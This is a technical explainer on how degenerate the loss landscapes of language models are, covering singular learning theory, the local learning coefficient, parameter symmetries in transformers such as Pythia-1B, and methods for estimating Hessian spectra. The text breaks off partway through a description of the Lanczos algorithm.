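# How degenerate are the loss landscapes of real language models? What direct measurements show

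## What degeneracy means and what the theory claims

The loss landscape of a neural network is its loss, the number that training lowers, as a function of all its parameters. Degeneracy is the extent to which parameters near a trained solution can change without raising the loss. Singular learning theory, a branch of mathematical statistics that Sumio Watanabe developed, treats neural networks as highly degenerate and relates how they learn to how degenerate they are. Some interpretability researchers have built on this theory by tracking a measure of degeneracy while a language model trains and interpreting changes in it as signs that the model's internal structure is changing. Their approach assumes that real language models are highly degenerate, which researchers can test by measurement.

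### Parameters, loss and curvature

A language model takes a stretch of text and gives a probability to every possible next token (a word or part of a word). It computes these probabilities using d numbers, called its parameters. The loss on each token in a text is minus the logarithm of the probability the model gave that token. Averaging this loss over text gives L(w), where w is the list of parameters. A minimum is a point w* where no small change to the parameters lowers L.

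At a minimum, the slope is zero in every direction, so the shape of the nearby landscape depends on second and higher derivatives. With a single parameter, a step of size t raises the loss by about ½ht², where h is the curvature. With d parameters, the second derivatives form a d × d matrix called the Hessian. Each eigenvector of the Hessian is a direction in parameter space, and its eigenvalue is the curvature along that direction. The rank of the Hessian is the number of nonzero eigenvalues.

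The Fisher information matrix F describes a model's predictions rather than its loss. When the parameters shift by a small vector δ, the old and new predictions differ by a Kullback–Leibler divergence (a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions) of about ½δᵀFδ. A divergence is never negative, so F has no negative eigenvalues. F would equal the Hessian at w* if the model reproduced the true distribution of text exactly, but no language model does, so the two can differ. Bushnaq, Mendel and colleagues (2024) note in *Using Degeneracy in the Loss Landscape for Mechanistic Interpretability* that a parameter change can alter the model's function without changing the average loss, if lower loss on some inputs offsets higher loss on others.

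A statistical model is regular if different parameters always give different predictions and its Fisher information matrix has only positive eigenvalues, and singular otherwise. Watanabe's *A Widely Applicable Bayesian Information Criterion* (2012) lists neural networks as singular, along with normal mixtures, Bayesian networks and hidden Markov models. Singularity usually comes from symmetries, redundant parameters and scaling invariances, according to *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory* (2026).

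Transformers, the architecture behind current language models, have such a symmetry in every attention head. Two of the head's matrices, W_V and W_O, act one after the other with nothing nonlinear in between, so only their product affects the output. Multiplying W_V by any invertible k × k matrix and W_O by its inverse therefore leaves the head's output unchanged. For a head of width k = 64, this gives 64² = 4,096 independent directions along which no prediction changes. This kind of degeneracy is undisputed, since it follows from the architecture alone. Bushnaq and colleagues expect trained networks to have further degeneracy, for instance where activations within a layer are linearly dependent, or where several units switch on for exactly the same inputs.

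### Three things that people call flat

A direction in parameter space can earn the name "flat" in three ways. The loss may not change along it at all, as in the attention head. The loss may rise quadratically, with a curvature so small that a measurement cannot tell it from zero. Or the curvature may be exactly zero while the loss rises with the fourth power of the distance. (A third-power term would make the loss fall on one side, which a minimum rules out.)

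How far one can walk along a direction before the loss has risen by a tolerance ε separates these cases:

| Loss along the direction | Curvature at the minimum | Distance at ε = 10⁻⁴ | Distance at ε = 10⁻⁸ | Distance at ε = 10⁻¹² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| w² | 2 | 0.01 | 0.0001 | 0.000001 |
| 0.0001w² | 0.0002 | 1 | 0.01 | 0.0001 |
| w⁴ | 0 | 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.001 |
| constant | 0 | no limit | no limit | no limit |

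At the coarsest tolerance, the weakly curved direction is ten times as loose as the quartic one. At 10⁻⁸ they tie, and by 10⁻¹² the quartic direction is looser. Each time ε falls by a factor of 10,000, a quadratic direction tightens a hundredfold, however weak its curvature, while a quartic direction tightens only tenfold. The Hessian doesn't measure this rate. It has a zero eigenvalue for both the quartic direction and the constant one, so it can't distinguish them. Hoogland, Wang and colleagues (2024) give this limitation as a reason for measuring degeneracy another way in *Loss Landscape Degeneracy Drives Stagewise Development in Transformers*.

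### The volume law

The other way is to measure volume. Draw a small ball around w* and let V(ε) be the volume of the part of the ball where the loss exceeds L(w*) by less than ε. As ε goes to zero this volume shrinks according to the law

V(ε) ~ c ε^λ (log 1/ε)^(m−1).

Watanabe discovered this form for the whole parameter space, and Lau, Furman and colleagues (2023) adapted it to the neighbourhood of a single minimum in *The Local Learning Coefficient*. The exponent λ is the local learning coefficient, a positive rational number. The multiplicity m is a positive whole number, and c is a constant. When m = 1, halving the tolerance divides the volume by 2^λ, so it takes λ more bits to specify parameters that meet the new tolerance.

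Suppose first that all d parameters matter in the ordinary way, with positive curvatures h₁ to h_d. The low-loss region is then an ellipsoid whose half-axis along the i-th eigenvector is √(2ε/hᵢ). Its volume is proportional to the product of these d lengths, each of which contributes a factor ε^(1/2), so V(ε) is proportional to ε^(d/2), giving λ = d/2 and m = 1. The curvatures affect only the constant c. Making every curvature a million times smaller would enlarge the region enormously but leave λ unchanged, which is why Hoogland and colleagues advise against picturing λ as the breadth of a basin.

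Degeneracy lowers λ because some sides of the region shrink more slowly than ε^(1/2). The side along a quartic direction shrinks as ε^(1/4), which adds ¼ to λ rather than ½. A direction along which the loss is constant adds nothing. In the simplest case, N_free of the N parameters can vary without changing the loss, and the loss is quadratic in the rest, so λ = ½(N − N_free). This is why people call 2λ an effective number of parameters. This number differs from the effective dimension, which is a soft count of Hessian eigenvalues above a chosen cutoff. *Review and Prospect of Algebraic Research in Equivalent Framework between Statistical Mechanics* (Watanabe, 2024) gives the general rule that λ equals N/2 at a unique minimum where every Hessian eigenvalue is positive, and falls strictly between 0 and N/2 when the Hessian's determinant is zero.

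### Four losses with two parameters

Four small examples, each with a minimum at the origin, show what λ registers.

For u² + v², the low-loss region is a disc of radius √ε and area πε, so λ = 1, which is the regular value d/2.

For (u + v)², the low-loss region is a diagonal strip. Its width is proportional to √ε and its length depends only on the size of the ball, so λ = ½. Changing either u or v alone raises the loss from its minimum, but the model has only one effective parameter, the sum u + v.

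For u² + v⁴, the region extends √ε along u and ε^(1/4) along v. Its area is about 3.5ε^(3/4), so λ = ¾.

The unusual case, u²v², is the loss of about the smallest possible deep network, which multiplies its input by v and then by u and is trained to output zero. The loss is zero on both axes, so the minima form a cross. In the square where u and v run from −1 to 1, the low-loss region is where |uv| < √ε, a cross whose arms get thinner away from the centre. Integration gives its area as 4√ε + 2√ε log(1/ε). For small ε the logarithmic term dominates, and comparing it with the volume law gives λ = ½ and m = 2.

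| Loss | Hessian eigenvalues at the origin | Half the rank | λ | m |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| u² + v² | 2, 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| (u + v)² | 4, 0 | ½ | ½ | 1 |
| u² + v⁴ | 2, 0 | ½ | ¾ | 1 |
| u²v² | 0, 0 | 0 | ½ | 2 |

Counting zero eigenvalues works for the first two rows but not after that. At the centre of the cross both eigenvalues are zero, so the count would imply that the model has no effective parameters, as though the loss were constant. But the low-loss region shrinks there about as fast as it does for one ordinary parameter. At a nearby minimum on the u axis, where the loss is the same, the Hessian has one positive eigenvalue. The count of effective parameters therefore rises from zero to one, while λ stays at ½. Also, u²v⁴ has the same all-zero Hessian at the origin as u²v², but its λ is ¼.

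The Hessian still constrains λ. If its rank is r, then λ lies between r/2 and r/2 + (d − r)/4, because a direction of zero curvature adds at most what a quartic direction adds. This range is very wide when r is small compared with d.

Watanabe gives two shortcuts for such cases. If a loss is a sum of terms in separate parameters, its λ is the sum of their λ values. If it is a product of such terms, its λ is the smallest of theirs, and in simple products like u²v² the multiplicity is the number of factors that share that smallest value. Harder losses need a change of coordinates that turns the loss into a product of powers, and a theorem of Heisuke Hironaka guarantees that one exists. For u² + v⁴, substituting u = xy² and v = y turns the loss into y⁴(1 + x²) and stretches area by a factor of y². Adding one to the power of y in the stretching factor and dividing by the power of y in the loss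 gives (2 + 1)/4 = ¾, as before.

Finding such coordinates for a real model is usually infeasible. Sergeant-Perthuis, Tsigaridas and Tsukahara (2026), in *Exact Algebraic Computation of Learning Coefficients for Two-Dimensional Singular Models*, describe an algorithm that computes the exact λ for any polynomial loss in two parameters. They applied it to networks that use the same two-parameter weight matrix in every layer and square the signal between layers. With one layer, λ is ¾ because the loss behaves like u² + v⁴. It drops to ¼ with two layers and 3/124 with five, so extra depth makes these networks more degenerate. Beyond two parameters, exact values are known only for special families such as deep linear networks and certain mixture models. For a language model, researchers have to estimate λ by sampling parameters near the trained ones.

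### Why λ counts as complexity

The volume law would be a geometric curiosity without Watanabe's result about learning. Consider a Bayesian learner, which starts with a spread of plausible parameters and reweights each one according to how well it predicts n observations. Minus the logarithm of the total weight left in a region is the region's free energy, F_n. Low free energy means that the learner, having seen the data, puts much of its belief there. Around a minimum w*, with L_n the average loss on the n observations,

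F_n = n L_n(w*) + λ log n − (m − 1) log log n + a remainder that stays bounded as n grows.

The λ comes from the volume law. After n observations, parameters whose loss exceeds the minimum by much more than 1/n have almost no posterior weight. The remaining weight is roughly the volume V(1/n), which is proportional to n^(−λ)(log n)^(m−1). The negative logarithm of this volume gives the two middle terms.

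For regular models, statisticians had long used the same formula with d/2 in place of λ. This is the Bayesian information criterion, which balances accuracy against size by adding a penalty of (d/2) log n for the model's parameters. The classical derivation approximates the loss by a quadratic and divides by the square root of the Hessian's determinant. In a singular model that determinant is zero at the minimum, and Murfet, Wei and colleagues (2020) argue in *Deep Learning is Singular, and That's Good* that the procedure is therefore not appropriate for neural networks. In Watanabe's formula λ takes the place of the parameter count, which is why it is called a measure of complexity.

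The formula also describes how the solution favoured within a single model depends on the amount of data. *Dynamical versus Bayesian Phase Transitions in a Toy Model of Superposition* (Chen, Lau and colleagues, 2023) studies a tiny network that compresses six input features into two dimensions, where good solutions arrange the features as regular polygons. The pentagon, which leaves one feature out, has λ = 7 and loss 0.0687. The hexagon has λ = 8.5 and loss 0.0482. Its λ is higher by 1.5 because the data constrain three more parameters (two weights and a bias), each adding ½. With few observations, the term λ log n favours the simpler pentagon, and with many, the term n L_n favours the more accurate hexagon. Chen and colleagues confirmed by sampling that the main transition the formula predicts occurs. They also found that ordinary training moves in the same direction, from high loss and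 low complexity to low loss and high complexity.

"Complexity" here is relative to a particular model, and it can differ from what a person would consider complex. Lau and colleagues construct a one-parameter model that blends the identity function with a random lookup table, and choose the blend so that the identity has λ = ½ and the lookup table has λ = 1/16. The lookup table therefore counts as simpler than the identity in that model.

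The free-energy formula is a theorem about Bayesian learning from independent observations as the amount of data goes to infinity, but language models are trained by gradient descent, which is not Bayesian updating. The theorem also assumes that, near the minimum, the variance of the log-likelihood ratio is at most a fixed multiple of its mean, and Lau and colleagues say it is unclear how reasonable this assumption is for real data. The formula therefore gives a reason to measure λ in language models, but it does not predict the result.

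### Four claims to test

Applied to language models, the theory leads to four claims that measurement can bear out or contradict.

1. Most directions are flat. Watanabe asserts, in a single sentence and without figures, that after training the rank of the Hessian in deep learning is generally far smaller than the number of parameters. A spectrum (the full set of eigenvalues) would show how many lie close to zero. It would not by itself show whether those are exact zeros.

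2. λ is far below d/2. That λ is below d/2 is hardly in doubt, since the attention-head symmetry alone is enough. But in a model of width 768 the matrices W_V and W_O of one head hold 98,304 parameters, and the symmetry frees 4,096 of them, about 4%. For λ to be far below d/2, most of the degeneracy has to come from what the network has learned, and no theorem gives the amount.

3. Degeneracy is more than small curvature. Lau and colleagues state outright that the loss of a neural network is not quadratic near its minima. They grant that the Hessian formula survives a benign kind of degeneracy. The rival possibility is that, apart from known symmetries, every direction is quadratic and many are merely very weak, in which case λ stays close to d/2 however flat the landscape looks. Bushnaq and colleagues illustrate the difficulty with the loss c²w² + w⁴, where c is small. At tolerances well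 above c⁴ the volume shrinks with exponent ¼, as if the quadratic term were absent, and only well below c⁴ does the true value of ½ appear. (Their paper prints the threshold as c^(1/4), but setting the two terms equal gives c⁴.) One measurement at one tolerance therefore cannot decide the matter.

4. Changes in degeneracy mark changes in internal structure. Hoogland and colleagues estimated λ throughout the training of a language model with about 3 million parameters, divided the training into five stages at the plateaus of the curve, and found that most of the stages coincided with recognizable changes in what the model computed. This claim could survive the failure of the previous one: an estimate that mostly reflects small curvatures might still move whenever the model reorganizes itself. The evidence so far has come after the fact. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review from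 November, notes that researchers have matched transitions in the estimates to known events only once training was over, and that nobody has yet used them to predict a transition before it happened.

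## Choosing the loss, the data, the checkpoint and the coordinates

To test these claims, a researcher has to choose a checkpoint (the parameters saved at one moment in training), a loss, a body of text and a set of units for the weights, and each of these choices can change the answer.

### Checkpoints that are not minima

The definition of λ requires a minimum. If the loss has a nonzero gradient at the checkpoint w₀, it is lower than L(w₀) in about half of any small ball around w₀. The volume where the loss stays below L(w₀) + ε therefore does not shrink to zero as ε does, and its exponent is 0. The parameters whose loss is within ε of L(w₀), above or below, form a thin slab whose volume has exponent 1. These two exponents are the same for every smooth loss with a nonzero gradient at w₀, so they don't measure degeneracy.

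Training usually stops before a language model reaches a minimum, because developers end it when the budget of text or computation runs out. The weights converge most slowly along the flattest directions. Gradient descent with learning rate η multiplies the remaining distance along an eigenvector of curvature h by 1 − ηh at each step, so after T steps the weights have barely moved towards the lowest point along directions with curvature far below 1/(ηT). The optimizers used for language models rescale their steps, which changes the directions that converge slowly but doesn't ensure convergence along all of them. Many training runs also add weight decay, a penalty on the squared size of the weights. Even a fully converged run then ends at a minimum of the loss plus the penalty, where the loss alone still slopes.

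The gradient norm, which is the length of the vector of slopes, is zero at a minimum, so it is one way to detect that a checkpoint isn't at one. But a gradient computed on a small batch of text contains sampling noise, which inflates the norm, so the measured value can be nonzero even at a minimum. The dot product of gradients from two independent batches estimates the squared norm without this bias. A small norm also doesn't imply that a minimum is close. Along an eigenvector with slope s and curvature h, the quadratic approximation puts the lowest point at a distance s/h, where the loss is s²/(2h) lower. For a slope of 10⁻⁵ and a curvature of 10⁻⁶, the distance is 10, which is very large for a weight, but the loss would fall by only 0.00005.

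Negative curvature also shows that a checkpoint is not at a minimum. One negative Hessian eigenvalue is enough, even if the gradient is zero. Researchers have found negative eigenvalues in the Hessians of large language models.

Hoogland and colleagues acknowledge that their checkpoints are typically not local minima and so violate the conditions under which λ exists, but they applied the estimator anyway. Their estimates were stable throughout training once they pulled the sampled parameters strongly enough towards the checkpoint, although in general an estimate centred away from a minimum can be negative. They call this stability an open problem and suggest that the estimator may be describing a different function that has a critical point (a point of zero slope) at the current parameters. Stability alone is weak evidence for this, because a strong enough pull would stabilise the estimate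 on any landscape.

### Cross-entropy or KL divergence

Ji, Wang and Sun (2026), in *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale*, avoid the problem by replacing the usual loss L(w), the cross-entropy on observed tokens. They use K(w), the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the checkpoint's predictions to those of the model with weights w, averaged over text. K is never negative and is zero at the checkpoint, so the checkpoint is an exact minimum even if its training was unfinished. The Hessian of K at the checkpoint is the Fisher information matrix F. Up to a constant, K is the cross-entropy on next tokens sampled from the checkpoint.

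The drawback is that K measures whether predictions stay the same, not whether they are good, so it rises when the model improves as well as when it gets worse. Suppose a word follows some phrase 70% of the time and the model gives it 60%. Correcting the model to 70% lowers the cross-entropy by 0.0216 nats (the unit of loss when logarithms are natural) but raises K by 0.0226 nats.

An exact identity relates the two losses. Write p* for the checkpoint's next-token probabilities, p for those of the altered model and q for the true ones. Then

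L(w) − L(w*) = K(w) + the average over contexts of Σ (p* − q) log(p/p*),

where the sum runs over possible next tokens. The extra term vanishes if the checkpoint already predicts the true distribution. Otherwise it can add degeneracy or remove it, as two models with a single parameter u show. Both minimize half the squared distance between output and target, for which K is half the squared distance between old and new outputs.

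| Output | Target | Loss near u = 0 | K near u = 0 | λ from the loss | λ from K |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (cos u, sin u) | (0, 0) | constant | about u²/2 | 0 | ½ |
| u² | −1 | about ½ + u² | u⁴/2 | ½ | ¼ |

The first model's output can vary freely while remaining equally wrong, so the loss is flat but K is not. In the second, a small change in u hardly alters the output, but the output is so far from the target that the loss still changes at order u².

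The Hessian of the cross-entropy splits in the same way, into F plus a term that weights the curvature of the model's outputs by the prediction errors p* − q. F has no negative eigenvalues, so any in the Hessian must come from the error term. A Fisher spectrum therefore can't show whether a checkpoint is a minimum, and its share of near-zero eigenvalues may differ from the Hessian's. Degeneracy is a property of the loss, so cross-entropy is the relevant quantity, despite the difficulties it raises about minima. K is useful for the related question of how freely the parameters can move without changing the model's predictions.

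Watanabe's theory assumes independent observations, but a transformer's training loss averages predictions made from overlapping stretches of the same text. To check whether this matters, Hoogland and colleagues estimated λ with overlapping and with independent observations for a small transformer trained on regression problems. The two estimates ranked the checkpoints identically and had similar values, except at the final checkpoint, where the estimate from overlapping observations was higher.

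### Which text, and how much of it

Both losses are averages over text, so changing the text changes the landscape. Consider Pythia-1B, a model with 1.01 billion parameters from a suite that the research group EleutherAI released together with checkpoints from throughout training. Its input embedding, a table with one row of 2,048 numbers for each of 50,304 tokens, holds 103 million parameters. If the text consists only of brackets, the rows for all other tokens have no effect on any prediction. About a tenth of the model is then exactly flat, for a reason that has nothing to do with what the model has learned. (Ji and colleagues did use strings of nested brackets, but they moved only one attention head or MLP at a time, where an MLP is the block of ordinary neurons in each layer. The embedding therefore didn't enter their measurements.)

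Less extreme changes of text can change an estimate of λ without changing λ itself. Ji and colleagues prove that two text distributions give the same λ for K if the probabilities they assign to each input are within a fixed factor of each other. Finite estimates can still differ, because the two distributions weight the same constraints differently. If one distribution contains inputs that the other never produces, λ itself can change. Ji and colleagues illustrate this with a component that writes a·m + b·g, where m depends only on the position in the text and g is a feature of the context. On synthetic text where g is always zero, b has no effect. On richer text b matters too, so the component looks less degenerate.

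The scoring rule also sets the scale of the loss. For one of their losses, Ji and colleagues scored only the closing brackets but divided by the total number of positions. Doubling the frequency of closing brackets would roughly double such a loss and all its curvatures. This would change the number of eigenvalues above a fixed cutoff but leave λ the same.

Using too little text creates flat directions that the model itself may not have. Each position adds at most 50,303 (one less than the number of possible tokens) to the rank of Pythia-1B's Fisher matrix. With fewer than about 20,000 positions, the matrix must have zero eigenvalues, whatever the model's weights are. A common shortcut builds a similar matrix from the gradient on one token per position. Each position then adds at most 1 to the rank, so removing this limit takes about a billion positions.

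### Units for the weights

Suppose a network with two weights multiplies its input by a and then by b, and its loss is ½(ab − 1)². Every pair with ab = 1 is a minimum and computes the same function.

| a | b | Hessian eigenvalues | λ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2, 0 | ½ |
| 10 | 0.1 | 100.01, 0 | ½ |
| 100 | 0.01 | 10,000.0001, 0 | ½ |

The nonzero eigenvalue is a² + b², which can be arbitrarily large. If a training run drifted from the first row to the second, the curvature would rise fiftyfold with no change in what the network does. Changing the units of the weights also changes the curvature without changing the network's behavior. If a researcher records a in units a hundred times larger, the curvature along it grows by a factor of 10,000.

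A change of units multiplies every volume by the same constant, so λ is unaffected. A smooth nonlinear change of coordinates stretches different places by different amounts, but near the minimum those amounts stay between two positive constants, so λ is again unaffected. A change of units also preserves the numbers of zero and negative eigenvalues, but not the sizes of the nonzero ones. A statement such as "90% of the eigenvalues lie below 10⁻⁶" therefore depends on the units. Numerical error hides exact zeros, so a measured spectrum supports statements of this kind rather than exact counts of zero eigenvalues.

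Ji and colleagues divided each weight matrix by the root-mean-square size of its entries, so that a displacement of one unit moves a weight by about its typical magnitude. They kept these sizes fixed at their values from the final checkpoint, so that a given displacement is the same change in weights at every point in training. For seven components, they repeated the measurement using each checkpoint's own sizes. The choice of units can also change λ̂, though not λ, because the sampler that produces λ̂ pulls parameters back toward the checkpoint according to their distance from it, and that distance depends on the units.

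Freezing some of the parameters can change λ. In an example from Ji and colleagues, the loss (y + x²)² has λ = ½ when both parameters vary. With y frozen at zero, the loss becomes x⁴ and λ falls to ¼. For u²v², the cross-shaped example in the previous section, freezing either parameter at zero makes the loss constant in the other, so each parameter alone has λ = 0 while the pair has λ = ½. A measurement on a single attention head therefore doesn't give that head's share of the whole model's λ.

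### Flat directions that the architecture guarantees

We can count the flat directions that come from the architecture alone using only the model's configuration. For example, Pythia-1B has 16 layers of 8 heads, each of width 256. The change of basis between W_V and W_O gives each head 256² = 65,536 flat directions.

Two more matrices in each head, W_Q and W_K, turn the text into queries and keys, whose dot products determine where the head attends. *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces* (2025) explains that in the basic design only the product of these matrices matters, so they have a free change of basis too. Rotary position encoding removes most of this freedom. It groups the coordinates of queries and keys into pairs and rotates each pair by an angle proportional to the token's position, so a change of basis now preserves the dot products only if it commutes with these rotations.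 *GaugeQuant* (2026) finds that one free rotation remains for each coordinate pair. Each pair can also be rescaled if the keys shrink as the queries grow, so each has two free directions in total.

Pythia applies the rotary encoding to only 64 of the 256 coordinates in each head, grouped into 32 pairs. These contribute 64 directions, and the other 192 coordinates, which the encoding does not restrict, contribute 192² = 36,864. The total is 36,928, compared with 256 for a head of the same width with rotary encoding on every coordinate. *Your Query Is My Key* (2026) reports that Wang and Wang have completely characterized these symmetries, including the rotary case, and verified that the transformations preserve a model's outputs to machine precision.

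A larger symmetry spans all the layers. Every head and MLP reads from and adds to a shared vector at each position, the residual stream, so one could rewrite the whole model with this vector in another basis. Normalization layers, which rescale the vector before each component reads it, limit the choice of basis. *Toward Manifest Relationality in Transformers via Symmetry Reduction* (2026) notes that they generally reduce a transformer's symmetries. *ARO* (2026) identifies rotations as a symmetry that remains under RMSNorm, the simplest common kind of normalization. Pythia's layer normalization also subtracts the mean of the coordinates, so for Pythia the rotation must leave the direction (1, 1, …, 1) fixed.

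The remaining entries are small. Each normalization layer multiplies its outputs by learned gains, and the next matrix can undo any rescaling of those gains. Adding the same vector to every row of the output matrix shifts the logits (the scores that the model converts into probabilities) of all tokens equally, so the probabilities don't change.

| Change that leaves every prediction the same | Count | Directions in Pythia-1B |
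|---|---|---|
| Basis between W_V and W_O | 256² in each of 128 heads | 8,388,608 |
| Basis between W_Q and W_K | 192² + 64 in each of 128 heads | 4,726,784 |
| Rotation of the residual stream | 2,047 × 2,046 / 2 | 2,094,081 |
| Normalization gains | 2,048 in each of 33 layers | 67,584 |
| Shared shift of the logits | 2,048 | 2,048 |

The two changes of basis inside the heads give a number of free directions equal to 1.3% of the parameter count, and all five rows together give about 1.5%. Shifts that one bias can absorb from another, and similar small symmetries, add well under a million more directions. The share is low partly because more than half of the parameters are in the MLPs, where a nonlinear function between the two weight matrices rules out a free change of basis.

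These directions need not have zero Hessian eigenvalues at a real checkpoint. In the two-weight network, the loss is constant along the curve ab = 4, which passes through a = b = 2. That point is not a minimum, and the Hessian there has eigenvalues 11 and −3, with −3 belonging to the curve's tangent direction. This eigenvalue is negative because the curve bends, so a straight step along the tangent leaves the curve and, on this slope, reaches lower loss. Arjevani (2026), in *Eigenvalues of the Hessian in Deep Learning*, shows that symmetry directions are guaranteed to have zero curvature only at critical points. The shift of the logits is an exception because it moves the parameters in straight lines, so it gives zero eigenvalues everywhere. The Fisher matrix has zero eigenvalues for all of these directions at any checkpoint, since moving along them changes no predictions.

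With g guaranteed directions, one can choose local coordinates so that the loss doesn't depend on g of them. Each of the other d − g coordinates adds at most ½ to λ, so

λ ≤ (d − g)/2.

For Pythia-1B, this lowers the upper bound on λ from 506 million to 498 million. λ could still be only a few thousand, but nearly all of the reduction to that level would have to come from the trained solution and the data.

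### Broken symmetry as a source of small eigenvalues

Hessian spectra of trained networks typically have a large cluster of eigenvalues near zero and a few isolated large ones, known as outliers. Arjevani's October 2026 paper attributes this pattern, including the remaining near-zero eigenvalues, to symmetries of the Hessian that needn't be symmetries of the weights.

The method first alters the problem slightly, for instance by removing a bias, making the data more regular or changing the units of the weights, so that the Hessian stays the same under a group of transformations. This symmetry forces the eigenvalues into sets of equal values and can force many of them to be zero. Undoing the alteration breaks the symmetry, and each set spreads into a cluster near its old value.

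In the smallest worked case, a three-layer network with 18 parameters classifies points from two Gaussian clouds. Without the final bias, the network has 16 parameters, and the Hessian at the best solution has ten zero eigenvalues and three pairs of equal nonzero eigenvalues. Restoring the bias raises the number of zeros to twelve, keeps one pair equal and splits the other two. A larger version has k clouds centred in random directions. If the centres are instead placed at right angles to one another, which makes the problem symmetric, only 2k − 1 eigenvalues stay well away from zero. Returning to random centres splits a group of k − 1 equal eigenvalues into k − 1 outliers. This explains the older observation that the number of outliers grows with the number of classes.

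The theory bears directly on whether degeneracy is more than small curvature. In these examples, some of the eigenvalues near zero are exactly zero and remain so when the symmetry breaks. Others are small but positive, including whole clusters in a regression problem that Arjevani studies. So even a full explanation of a cluster doesn't establish whether its eigenvalues are exactly zero.

Arjevani also finds that the ordinary symmetries of the weights generally account for a vanishing fraction of the zeros, in line with the count for Pythia-1B. One example is a three-layer network of width 100 whose second-layer weights and biases are all positive. It uses ReLU units, which output zero for negative inputs and pass positive ones through unchanged. At least 10,200 of the 20,301 eigenvalues of its Fisher matrix are zero, and symmetries of the weights account for only 200 of them. Most of the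 others arise because every unit in the second layer is always on, so the layer acts as a plain matrix. This mechanism doesn't carry over to Pythia, whose MLPs use a smooth function called GELU. Arjevani shows that replacing ReLU with GELU removes these extra zeros.

For transformers, the only evidence is a toy example that Arjevani presents as a brief preview. It has one attention head, whose trainable parameters are three vectors of length h, and no MLP. Arjevani sets the vectors by hand so that the head solves a simple prediction task perfectly. Of the Hessian's 3h eigenvalues, 3h − 3 are zero. But because the head makes no prediction errors, its Hessian equals its Fisher matrix, which isn't true of a language model. Its inputs also follow a distribution far more regular than text. The best hint that the idea might extend further comes from an image classifier trained on handwritten digits.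 Approximate symmetries between the classes emerged in its later layers during training. Testing the theory on a language model would require finding such symmetries in its hidden layers and checking whether its small eigenvalues fall into the groups those symmetries imply.

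## Measuring a Hessian spectrum without building the Hessian

A model with a billion parameters has a Hessian with 10¹⁸ entries. Storing them as four-byte numbers would take four million terabytes, and finding all the eigenvalues by the standard method would take around 10²⁷ operations. But a researcher can multiply the Hessian by a vector without building the Hessian. Each product takes about as much compute as a few gradient computations, and a modest number of products gives an approximate spectrum.

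### Multiplying by the Hessian

The Hessian H holds the second derivatives of the loss, so the Hessian-vector product Hv is the rate at which the gradient ∇L changes when the parameters move in the direction v.

One way to compute Hv is to run backpropagation twice. Backpropagation finds the gradient of a single number by working backwards through the steps that produced it. The first run gives ∇L. The dot product of ∇L with a fixed v is a single number that depends on the parameters, so a second run can differentiate it. Its derivative with respect to the i-th parameter is Σⱼ Hᵢⱼvⱼ, which is the i-th entry of Hv. Pearlmutter (1993), in *Fast Exact Multiplication by the Hessian*, reached the same product by differentiating each equation of ordinary backpropagation along v, and showed that this takes about as much computation as a gradient. In a benchmark on ICLR Blogposts, computing Hv with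 current software took two to four times as long as computing a gradient and used two to three times the memory.

The other way is to compute the gradient at two nearby points and subtract:

Hv ≈ [∇L(w + tv) − ∇L(w − tv)] / 2t.

The two-weight network with loss ½(ab − 1)² can be used to check both ways of computing Hv. At a = b = 2, take v = (1, 1). The dot product of the gradient with v is (ab − 1)(a + b), and its derivatives with respect to a and b are both 11, so Hv = (11, 11). For the finite-difference estimate with t = 0.1, each entry of the gradient is 7.161 at a = b = 2.1 and 4.959 at a = b = 1.9. Dividing the difference by 2t = 0.2 gives 11.01 for each entry of Hv.

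Researchers accept the approximation because exact products are hard to compute when a model's parameters are split across many GPUs. Fully sharded data parallelism, a popular way to split them, discards the record of the computation that a second backward pass needs. *HessFormer* (Granziol, 2025) kept double backpropagation by placing whole layers on different GPUs, which leaves most of the GPUs idle at any moment. *Hessian Spectral Analysis at Foundation Model Scale* (Granziol and Juarev, 2026) switched to the difference of gradients, which needs only ordinary backward passes. On a model with 32 billion parameters, this cut the time per product from 90 seconds to 22.

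### How large a step to take

A large step t causes truncation error, because the curvature changes between the two points. A small step causes rounding error, because the two gradients are then almost equal and their difference is mostly lost digits. Granziol and Juarev bound the total by

(t²/6)·A + (a constant)·(u/t)·B,

where A is the size of a fourth derivative of the loss along v, B is the length of the gradient, and u is the relative rounding error of the number format. The bound is smallest when t is roughly the cube root of uB/A. They give these working values for float32, which keeps about seven significant digits, and bfloat16, which keeps two or three:

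| Format | Rounding error u | Best step t | Typical error in Hv |
|---|---|---|---|
| float32 | 1.2 × 10⁻⁷ | 10⁻³ to 10⁻² | 10⁻⁵ |
| bfloat16 | 3.9 × 10⁻³ | 10⁻¹ | 10⁻² |

These steps are close to the cube root of u, which amounts to assuming that A and B are about equal.

Pearlmutter pointed out that rounding can also erase most of v when tv is added to the weights, a loss this bound leaves out. In Pythia-160M, a smaller model from the Pythia suite, a random v of length 1 has entries of about 0.00008, so a step of 10⁻³ moves a typical weight by 8 × 10⁻⁸. Neighbouring float32 numbers are about 2 × 10⁻⁹ apart around 0.02, a plausible size for a weight, so the move isn't rounded away. Neighbouring bfloat16 numbers are about 10⁻⁴ apart there, so the weight wouldn't move at all, even with the step of 0.1 in the table. The weights therefore need higher precision than the gradients. The problem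 also grows with the model, since a typical entry of v shrinks as 1/√d.

Truncation error can make a curvature of exactly zero look positive. If the loss rises as x⁴ along v, the true curvature is zero, but the difference of gradients gives 4t². With t = 10⁻³, a quartic direction looks like a quadratic one with curvature 4 × 10⁻⁶.

### Lanczos, step by step

The Lanczos algorithm turns a series of these products into a small matrix whose eigenvalues approximate those of H. It starts from a vector q₁ of length 1, and each step j does the following:

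1. Compute Hqⱼ.
2. Set αⱼ = qⱼ·Hqⱼ, the curvature of the loss along qⱼ.
3. Subtract αⱼqⱼ from Hqⱼ and, after the first step, also βⱼ₋₁qⱼ₋₁.
4. Set βⱼ to the length of what remains, and divide by it to get qⱼ₊₁.

Each new vector is perpendicular to all the earlier ones, although step 3 removes only the components along the last two. The components of Hqⱼ along the other vectors are already zero because H is symmetric. For an earlier vector qᵢ, qᵢ·Hqⱼ equals Hqᵢ·qⱼ, and Hqᵢ is a combination of q₁ to qᵢ₊₁, all of which are perpendicular to qⱼ when i is less than j − 1.

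After k steps, the α's go on the diagonal of a k × k matrix T, the β's go next to the diagonal, and every other entry is zero. T is small enough to diagonalize on any computer. Its eigenvalues are called Ritz values. Each Ritz value has a weight, the squared first entry of its unit eigenvector, and the weights add up to 1.

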